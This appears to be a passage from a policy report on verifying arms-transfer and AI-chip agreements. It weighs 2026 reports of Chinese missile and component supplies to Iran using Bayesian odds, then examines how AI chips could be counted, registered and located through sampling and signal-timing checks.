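In July, Reuters described a signed contract for 300 to 400 launchers, worth $60 million to $70 million. The report, which The Straits Times published as *Iran to get Chinese shoulder-launched missile systems in weeks, sources say*, cites three people familiar with the deal. They named the missiles as the QW-12 and FN-16 and the intermediary as Zhongqing Baoshang International Investment, a Hong Kong company. They said the first consignment was due within weeks, by air from Urumqi in western China and then through Pakistan.

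The same people warned that quantities and dates could still change. A European security source knew of several contracts under discussion, and a Middle Eastern one knew that Iran wanted such missiles but did not know of any signed deal. China's foreign ministry called the reports "completely groundless". The Pakistani military's press office called talk of Pakistani involvement "absolutely concocted and false".

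Counting flights would have done little to help check this contract. If each launcher and missile weighed 50 kg in its crate, 400 would weigh 20 tonnes, less than half of what a single Il-76 can lift. Investigators would have had to identify one flight among all the ordinary ones, or find a record of the cargo.

In September, the Wall Street Journal's *Iran Has a Secret Weapon in Its War With America* (Jones, Emont and colleagues, 2026) drew on Iranian customs records for parts rather than missiles. It found about 1,300 shipments from China to Iran's defence ministry between January and the end of June that included dual-use components. The goods included electric motors, satellite-navigation devices and parts for aircraft engines. The records listed some of the goods as defence imports exempt from Iranian tariffs, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone,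 missile components this year*.

These records are strong evidence that the goods arrived, because they come from the receiving country and list a military recipient. Matching them with Chinese export declarations would make the evidence stronger, although a dealer might have declared the same motors as ordinary machinery. China replied that it strictly controls exports of dual-use goods and rejects unilateral American sanctions.

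The figure of 1,300 shipments covers six months, so an unknown share arrived before Xi is said to have promised anything. A shipment is also much smaller than a planeload. About 50 arrived each week on average, while Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under American sanctions, was making only about 27 flights a week from China at the end of April. However, some consignments did arrive after the Beijing summit. One carrying electronics landed in June on the day Iran and the United States agreed a truce, and more than a dozen others followed two days later with over $6 million of parts for possible use in drones.

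Mahan Air flew from China only four times a week at the beginning of March, so its flights increased almost sevenfold. That comparison probably exaggerates the growth in supply. The war was only days old then, so flights may have been unusually low. The United States later blockaded Iran's ports, which gave importers a reason to send goods by air instead of by sea. The rise shows only that the air route had more capacity.

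American officials also accused Chinese companies of helping Iran with satellite images. The US State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) names one company that supplied images to Iran and another that collected them in response to Iranian requests. Images would fall under "intelligence" in Perdue's list, but investigators cannot check their delivery by counting cargoes because images don't pass through border posts.

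In November, the United States sanctioned Vanguard Tactical Supply, a company in Nigeria, and the head of Armory Alliance, who is based in Russia. It accused their network of using false end users to obtain Chinese shoulder-fired missiles for Iran. Yeni Şafak's *US sanctions trio over alleged Iran air defense scheme* notes that the State Department did not say when the alleged scheme took place or whether Iran received any of the missiles.

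| Evidence | Stage it supports | Whom it implicates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence leaks in April | Intent | The Chinese government |
| Intelligence leaks in May | Intent, with officials divided on dispatch | Chinese companies, perhaps with the government's knowledge |
| American sanctions in June | Purchase, perhaps dispatch | A Belarusian broker and companies in China |
| Reuters report in July | Contract and a planned route | A Hong Kong intermediary and an unnamed Chinese supplier |
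| Iranian customs data in September | Arrival of parts | Chinese companies |
| American sanctions in November | Attempted purchase | Brokers in Belarus, Russia and Nigeria |

### The state and the companies

CNN's sources said the Chinese government was preparing a delivery. A month later, the officials who spoke to The New York Times said they did not believe the government had formally approved the sales, but they thought it unlikely that Chinese companies had held such talks without its knowledge. The June and November sanctions targeted companies and brokers, and the State Department did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the sales.

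Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's.

A state can also be at fault for failing to stop a sale. Resolution 1929 requires governments to prevent their nationals from supplying arms, so China could breach it without ordering a sale, if officials knew about one and let it go ahead. That argument depends on the embargo still being in force, which China disputes. The promise that Trump described covered companies, so an investigator could find that China broke it without proving who ordered the sale. But China would need to confirm that it had made the promise in those terms.

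The type of goods also affects how likely the government is to have known. State-owned manufacturers make China's shoulder-fired missiles, and an exporter needs a government licence to sell them abroad. A few hundred could hardly leave the country unless officials approved the sale, were bribed or were deceived about the end user. Electric motors and navigation devices have thousands of civilian buyers, and a small trading company can ship them without attracting attention. The missile reports, if true, would therefore implicate the Chinese government more directly than the shipments of parts, but only the parts are proven to have arrived.

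### Combining the reports

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each piece of evidence should change their view. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 0.25 (20 ÷ 80).

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)**

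Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that at least some Chinese shoulder-fired missiles reached Iran after the Beijing summit. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen to show the method. A newspaper then reports a deal, citing an anonymous official. The analyst thinks such a report would appear 60 per cent of the time if missiles were delivered, and 20 per cent of the time if they were not, because deals fall through and officials make mistakes. The report is three times as likely if missiles were delivered, so it triples the odds that they were.

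Suppose a second newspaper publishes the same story. If it has a separate source who learned of the deal in a different way, its report triples the odds again. But if its reporters spoke to the same official, they would probably hear the same story whether or not it was true. The analyst might think they would print it 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 75 per cent of the time if it was false. In that case, the second report multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

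| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 0.25 × 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Two reports from the same source | 0.25 × 3 × 1.2 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Two reports from independent sources | 0.25 × 3 × 3 | 2.25 | 69% |

The mistake grows with each repetition. An analyst who read five articles based on one official's account and treated them as independent would put the probability at 98 per cent. If the other four articles added no evidence, the correct probability would still be 43 per cent.

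China's denials barely change the result, since its government would almost certainly deny a secret delivery whether or not it had happened. Finding no missiles is stronger evidence. Suppose investigators would have had a 30 per cent chance of recovering a Chinese launcher or fragment with a recent date if missiles had arrived. Finding none multiplies the odds of a delivery by 0.7, which lowers the probability from 69 per cent to 61 per cent.

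The difficult step is deciding which of the real reports are independent. The leaks in April and May and the sanctions in June and November all came from the US government, and may rest on the same intercepted messages or informant. For example, the Nigerian company in the November sanctions fits the May report of a route through Africa, but the officials behind both could have read the same file. The match may therefore show only that the American account is consistent.

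The Reuters report is the most likely to be independent evidence. It cites security officials from Europe and the Middle East and people familiar with the deal, although it does not reveal how its three main sources knew about the deal. Its details also differ from the American ones. Reuters describes an intermediary in Hong Kong and a route through Pakistan, while the Americans describe a broker in Belarus, and their only clue to the route points to Africa.

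There may have been two deals, or the parties may have changed the broker and route after the United States sanctioned Armory Alliance in May. One account may also be wrong. If there were two deals, the reports together support the conclusion that Iran tried to buy missiles and Chinese suppliers were willing to sell them, but they don't corroborate each other on whether any particular shipment arrived.

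A finding against the Chinese government requires showing both that the missiles arrived and that the government knew. Suppose the chance that they arrived is 69 per cent and, if they did, the chance that the government knew is 80 per cent. The chance that both are true is then 0.69 × 0.8, or 55 per cent. Each further condition, such as delivery after the promise, lowers that chance.

On the public evidence, Chinese companies very probably supplied Iran's defence ministry with parts useful for drones and missiles, including some after the Beijing summit. Those deliveries went against the demand Perdue described but did not clearly break the promise Trump described. Iran probably also tried to buy hundreds of Chinese shoulder-fired missiles and may have signed a contract for them, but the reports do not establish that the missiles arrived.

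### Accusing wrongly and keeping quiet

How strong the evidence must be before a government makes an accusation depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the violation happened, F the cost of a false accusation and S the cost of staying silent about a real violation. The expected cost of accusing is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of silence is p × S. Accusing is the better choice when:

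**p > F ÷ (F + S)**

If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as wrongly staying silent, the government should be more than 80 per cent sure before making an accusation. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, it needs to be only more than 50 per cent sure.

The case of Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how much harm a false accusation can do. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for uranium centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes had the same 81 mm diameter as artillery rockets that Iraq already made.

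An American intelligence assessment in October 2002 recorded the disagreement but adopted the CIA's view. A month earlier Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence for that claim. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

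The analysts had been right about the item, the quantity and the buyer, but wrong about the purpose. Analysts could make the same mistake with dual-use parts for Iran, because an electric motor can go into a drone or a pump. The customs data make that mistake less likely because they list the defence ministry as the recipient, but the ministry could also use the motors in pumps.

Chinese officials can cite the case of the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, whenever the United States accuses China on the basis of intelligence it will not publish. In 1993 the United States accused the ship of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The *Yinhe* waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam. They found neither of the two chemicals that the Americans had named.

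A false accusation over Iran could also have led to a mistaken tariff, which would have harmed both economies and made the next accusation harder to believe. Trump said in April that China would face a 50 per cent tariff "if we catch them" supplying weapons, according to The Indian Express' *‘President Xi will give me a big, fat hug’*. In the same interview, he said he doubted the reports about missiles because of his relationship with Xi.

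Staying silent also carries risks. A few hundred shoulder-fired missiles could bring down American planes and helicopters. Other suppliers may conclude that they can ignore such promises. And a government that has publicly praised a promise finds it harder each month to admit that the other side broke it.

A private warning often makes sense when the evidence is too weak for a public accusation. If an unfounded warning would do only a ninth as much harm as ignoring a real delivery, the probability of a delivery needed to justify a warning falls to 10 per cent. The Americans seem to have taken this approach. Perdue said that they had warned China weeks before the September summit, and that China had since "pulled some things down". He did not say what these were.

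Successful warnings make the evidence harder to interpret. If China cancelled a missile shipment in response to a warning, no missiles would reach Iran for anyone to recover, and the public record would look much the same as if China had never planned to send them. The people who gave the warning might count the absence of missiles as a success for verification, while China could cite it as proof that the intelligence was wrong.

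### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took up this problem in a 1961 Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection—What?* He argued that detection would deter a government only if it expected to lose more from the response than it gained by cheating. Most discussion at the time was about how to detect violations.

The response to a violation is often uncertain. The evidence may be ambiguous, and the injured government may not want to spend more on weapons or admit that its agreement has failed. The violator can exploit this by cheating gradually or by offering an explanation that others want to believe. Britain, for example, accepted German submarines in 1935 instead of enforcing the Treaty of Versailles.

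Better detection may not be enough to deter secret deliveries if punishment is unlikely. Suppose a supplier would gain 10 units from a secret delivery and lose 100 if the other side punished it. If the chance of detection is 80 per cent and the chance of punishment after detection is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40 units, which is more than the gain. If the chance of punishment after detection falls to 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 4 units. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 5 units, half the gain.

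The United States responded in 2026 mainly by sanctioning intermediaries. The Treasury and the State Department announced sanctions in May, June, September and November. Iran Watch's *Library Documents on Iran's Missile Program* includes notices from 29 September, four days after Perdue described China's assurances, that name suppliers of weapons and components to Iran's defence ministry. Sanctions can cut a broker off from banks and make other dealers more cautious, but they do little harm to the Chinese government, and a network can replace a broker.

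The United States had good reasons for this restraint. The evidence against companies was stronger than the evidence against the Chinese government, and the United States had other business with China, including trade. But a supplier could conclude that the United States would punish a broker in Minsk and take the government in Beijing at its word. In July, Trump said "I think I trust them" about Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who he said had made a similar promise.

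### The veto on UN monitoring

A UN panel of experts could have put these questions to China, Pakistan and Belarus and published their answers. The restored sanctions on Iran provided for such a panel, but it never began work. The UN Secretariat proposed eight experts in April 2026, and China and Russia rejected them, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The sanctions committee had no chair and could not work either.

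The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 17 September the United States asked the Security Council to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

Russia's ambassador said the draft had no legal basis because the sanctions had ended in October 2025. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, accused the two countries of blocking experts who would have "shined the light" on banned cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions themselves still bound every UN member.

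China's veto is weak evidence that it was hiding a delivery. China had an interest in preventing an investigation into its own companies, but it had also rejected the restored sanctions from the beginning, and accepting a panel to monitor them would have undermined its legal position. It would probably have voted the same way whether or not any missiles had reached Iran.

France, which held the Council's presidency, said it would study how to ensure that states enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN that would include Britain, France, Germany and the United States, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). It would follow the model of the group that replaced the North Korea panel. The team could publish American intelligence alongside evidence from other governments, but one of its members would be at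 war with Iran, and the other three restored the sanctions that China and Russia reject.

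## Counting AI chips and confirming where they are

Inspectors could count AI chips with the methods they use for missiles and plutonium. Each chip is a separate item, so the records should match the physical count exactly, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a chip is small enough to carry in a bag, and millions were already in use before any government tried to track them.

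### From the wafer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It then finishes each chip by mounting the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies build the chips into servers and ship the servers to data centres.

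| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered to each factory |
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Wafers printed with each design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sent to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Many, including Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn | Chips received and servers shipped |
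| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and many smaller owners | Chips installed |

According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59.

Inspectors would do better to count AI chips at advanced packaging than at the wafer stage, just as they counted Soviet missiles at final assembly. The four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most of the other wafers went into chips for phones, computers and network equipment, so a manufacturer could hide AI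 processors among them. But the same four companies take 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging.

Memory shipments give inspectors a second way to count chips. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and the older H200 has 141 GB. Suppose memory makers report sending 28.8 million GB for B300s, enough for 100,000 chips, but the packaging plant reports finishing only 90,000. The missing memory could supply 10,000 more B300s or about 20,000 H200s. The plant might say that the other 10,000 chips failed their tests and were scrapped. Inspectors would then need to see the scrap to confirm this, just as nuclear inspectors measure the uranium in a plant's waste.

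Counting chips at TSMC would miss those made in Chinese factories. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). China also bought memory in bulk before the United States restricted sales. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of it to Chinese customers in December 2024, enough for 875,000 chips if each needs eight stacks. Inspectors would need access to the Chinese factories and would need to count any memory still in storage when inspections begin.

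### Estimating who owns the chips

No international inspectors count AI chips today, so researchers estimate the number from company accounts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of these to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million to "other" owners.

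These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates chip counts from Nvidia's revenue. If Nvidia earns $3 billion from a chip that sells for $30,000, it has sold about 100,000 of them. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. For 2024, it attributes 21 per cent of the revenue to Microsoft, 11 per cent to Meta, and 8 per cent each to Amazon and Google. The biggest buyers pay perhaps 5 to 10 per cent less per chip than others, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent.

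Epoch AI also used electricity to estimate the number of chips at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or about 1,470 watts per chip, including the rest of the server. Its quarterly reports for 2025 gave only the megawatts, so Epoch AI divided these by the power each type of chip needs and estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 more chips. At typical rental prices, all its chips together would have earned about $4.9 billion that year. CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion, so the estimate is probably close.

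Few other owners publish enough to allow such a check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90 per cent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the central estimate for one type of chip is 300,000, the range would be 200,000 to 450,000. That is precise enough to compare Google with China, but much too rough to show whether a country has exceeded a limit by 5 per cent.

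The total is also out of date, because it covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of the earlier world total.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates, based on customs records, indicating that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent. The two Chinese shares cover different periods, and they differ in whether they count chips by location or by owner. A Chinese company may own chips in Malaysia, for example. The 5 per cent figure also left out smuggled chips.

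### Untraced chips and hidden chips

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "other" are what remained after Epoch AI subtracted the holdings it could estimate by owner. Like the material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, this remainder includes every error in the other figures.

Most of the uncounted AI computing power probably belongs to ordinary businesses. Dozens of smaller companies rent out AI chips, and governments from France to Singapore have backed national computing projects. Nvidia earned 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025. The carmaker Tesla said it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips for training in September that year. Nobody has added up these owners' chips, although the owners are not hiding them.

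Part of the remainder was a counting error. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) discovered that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. An inspector could have mistaken these double-counted chips for evidence of a secret data centre.

Smugglers diverted some of the chips in the remainder, and Epoch AI estimates that they took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China in 2024 and 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

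That limit is only as accurate as the figures for the known owners. Epoch AI assumes that the chips Nvidia attributed to its largest customers went to them. It also counts chips when Nvidia delivers them to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, so some chips counted as traced may still be in a warehouse. The data also show who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres abroad, and that most leading AI developers rent their chips.

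### A chip registry

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a record of each chip's identity, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry. Belfield's proposal would begin with unique identifiers and a registry, and later add random audits and a record of each transfer. Countries would have a reason to join, because only those that accept inspections of their AI industry could import the most advanced chips.

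The packaging plant would enter each chip in the registry when it was finished. The server assembler, the buyer and any later owner would then report receiving it. If the assembler reported sending 8,000 chips to a data centre and the data centre reported receiving 7,200, the registry would show which 800 were missing. Matching these reports would be much easier than matching yearly totals of chemicals, because both parties would report the same numbered items.

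Resale is one weak point. If a company goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the servers to a dealer who doesn't know about the registry. Data centres also have complicated ownership, such as joint ventures with outside investors. The registry would therefore need to list each chip's operator as well as its owner, and both the seller and the buyer would have to report each sale.

Owners can explain missing chips by claiming that they broke. Suppose a company has a million chips and 5 per cent of them fail each year. If it secretly sells 2,000 working chips and reports them as broken, its reported failure rate will rise only from 5 to 5.2 per cent. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring owners to hand in broken chips or destroy them in front of a witness.

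Labels are easy to change. Smugglers in an operation that American investigators broke up in 2025 allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. A seller could also put a genuine label on a worthless chip and leave it in the rack for inspectors to find. Instead of relying on labels, inspectors could check the secret digital key in each advanced AI chip, which lets the chip prove its identity electronically.

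The hardest problem is chips made before the registry began. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would be as uncertain about how many existed at the start as they would be with old plutonium. The older chips' share of total computing power would shrink as new chips were added. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the older chips would make up 40 per cent of it after one year and 16 per cent after two. But an agreement that capped production would stop this growth, so the older chips would remain a large share for as long as they worked.

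### How many chips to check

Inspectors can test a registry by picking chips at random and asking to see them. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of them are missing. For a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, the formula for cans of plutonium gives:

**n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300**

The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing. If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, inspectors would need only about 300 checks to detect the loss. Detecting a smaller loss would take far more checks.

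| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Finding that some chips are missing does not show how many are missing in total. If three of the 300 sampled chips were missing, the best estimate of the total would be 1,000, but the 95 per cent range would be about 200 to 2,900. The inspectors would need a larger sample, or a full count at the site where the three should have been.

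Inspectors also have to count each server, rather than each chip, as one check. Many servers hold eight chips, which are probably all present or all missing, so after checking one chip, checking the other seven adds almost nothing. Opening 38 servers therefore counts as about 38 checks, not 304. If someone has sold 125 complete servers out of 12,500, checking 38 gives only a 32 per cent chance of finding that any are missing. For a 95 per cent chance, inspectors would have to look for about 300 different servers.

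These servers could be in dozens of cities. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start physical inspections immediately, but only if inspectors have access to the data centres. Alternatively, each chip could report its location remotely.

### Timing a chip's reply

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate AI chips because its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and an owner can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Researchers have instead proposed measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

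The message comes from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. It sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

**greatest possible distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2**

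If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of it. The chip could be in Malaysia, Thailand or much of Indonesia, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays. A common rule of thumb is that data travels across the internet at four-ninths of the speed of light, which would put the chip about 670 km away. Inspectors cannot rely on this shorter distance, because a smuggler might have an unusually fast connection.

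Slow networks make the test less useful. If congestion doubles the delay to 20 milliseconds, the test can show only that the chip is within 3,000 km, which no longer rules out southern China, even if the chip has not moved. Inspectors can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, because interference can add to the delay but cannot reduce it below the time light needs to make the trip.

They can also use several servers. If a chip is within 1,500 km of one and within 1,000 km of another, it must be where the two circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using network data as an additional check.

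Near a border, the landmark server has to be very close to the chip. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could show that a chip is outside China only if the chip's reply came back in less than a millisecond. For this reason, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes putting landmark servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. Manufacturers would send a software update, and the US Commerce Department would periodically ask exporters or users to run the test. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

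### Faking the reply

A smuggler could try to relay the messages through a computer in Malaysia, which would receive the landmark server's message, pass it to a chip in China and send back the chip's answer. This might get past a check based on internet addresses, but it would not get past the timing test, because the signal would still have to travel to China and back.

Copying the key is a more serious threat. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server. That computer would answer correctly and on time, wherever the chip was. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem for remote location checks, and think chips would probably need better defences against tampering.

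In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, their method recognised the same chip up to 100 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but a registry would have to distinguish millions of chips, some belonging to owners trying to defeat the test.

An owner could also disconnect the chip. A chip may not respond because someone has smuggled it, but also because it has broken, the owner has switched it off, or the data centre does not allow outside connections. As with a ship that turns off its transponder, a missing signal is a reason to investigate but does not prove a violation.

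*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, rather than be impossible to tamper with. This works only if someone later inspects the chip. Remote tests could cover every chip each week, while inspectors visited a few hundred at random. If a smuggler had copied the keys of 1,000 chips out of 100,000 and moved the chips, 300 visits would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the smuggling.

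Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build control features into their chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of these chips to be in use.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

US law may soon require location checks. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

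Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final version of the defence bill. The act is not yet law, because Congress still has to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to tell the government if they suspected that any had reached a banned user, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). It does not require the timing test. It would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (Infobae, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

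A sworn statement has the same weakness as an end-user certificate, since a smuggler will sign either. The timing test is the hardest of the three methods to evade. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that it was also the cheapest.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

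Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smugglers. According to The Korea Times, Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool that verifies their chips' location and identity.

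This is a real change, but it leaves the checking to the company that sells the chips. Nvidia loses a customer if it reports a diversion, and it has publicly described the known cases as insignificant. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if a government or an independent body ran the landmark servers and received the raw measurements.

Even a perfect location test would not show who was using a chip, because a Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet. The government also could not use the act to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. In 2027, Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require each advanced chip to check that it had a valid licence before operating.

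### Measuring a limit on sales

The United States allows some sales of less advanced AI chips to China. By late November 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 of these chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that a House committee released. The approved chips included Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X.

These are approvals, not deliveries, so reporting 880,000 chips as China's imports would be the same mistake as comparing the arms a government authorised with the arms its customer received. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, when it paused production to wait for Chinese import approvals. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region, according to Eastland. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would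 be 80,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

To check a cap on deliveries, inspectors would have to add up the chips shipped under each licence, compare the total with Chinese import records and visit a sample of the buyers. They would also need to know what the cap counts. The table shows how much computing power 880,000 chips of each model would provide.

| Model | H100-equivalents per chip | Total for 880,000 chips |
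|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 132,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 880,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.0 million |

If all the approved chips were H200s and all arrived, they would add nearly 80 per cent to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese customers at the end of 2025.

A cap in H100-equivalents would stop a seller from switching to faster chips, but the unit measures only how many calculations a chip can do per second, and running a finished AI model also depends heavily on memory. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Those chips amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models. A cap could set separate limits for calculations per second and for memory.

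The American licences also require exporters to show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Analysts can test this by calculating which parts the exported chips use, and how many. The 250,000 H200s contain about 35 million GB of memory, enough for roughly 122,000 of the faster B300s. Memory makers had almost nothing left to sell, so the H200s probably used memory that American customers wanted.

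The Institute for Progress reaches the same conclusion from Nvidia's decision in March to move production capacity from H200s to newer chips for American buyers. Nvidia could reply that those buyers would not have received more chips even without the Chinese orders, for example because packaging or wafers were also short. To settle this, officials would have to work out what Nvidia would have built without those orders. They could check compliance with a fixed limit on the number of chips from shipping records alone.

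## Finding AI chips sent through third countries

The United States decides on its own which AI chips China may buy. China, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have never promised to respect those limits. Sending a chip to Shanghai through Kuala Lumpur may therefore break American law, but it breaks no agreement between states. This means we can use the smuggling cases to judge methods of finding diverted chips, but not the strength of a treaty.

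Records of restricted chips in China would probably be much harder to find if China promised in a treaty not to import the chips. Chinese law does not forbid their sale, so buyers inside China now have little reason to hide them. Chinese tax invoices show that the company Sharetronic sold a subsidiary 308 servers with restricted chips for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found public procurement records of Chinese universities buying restricted chips.

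### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

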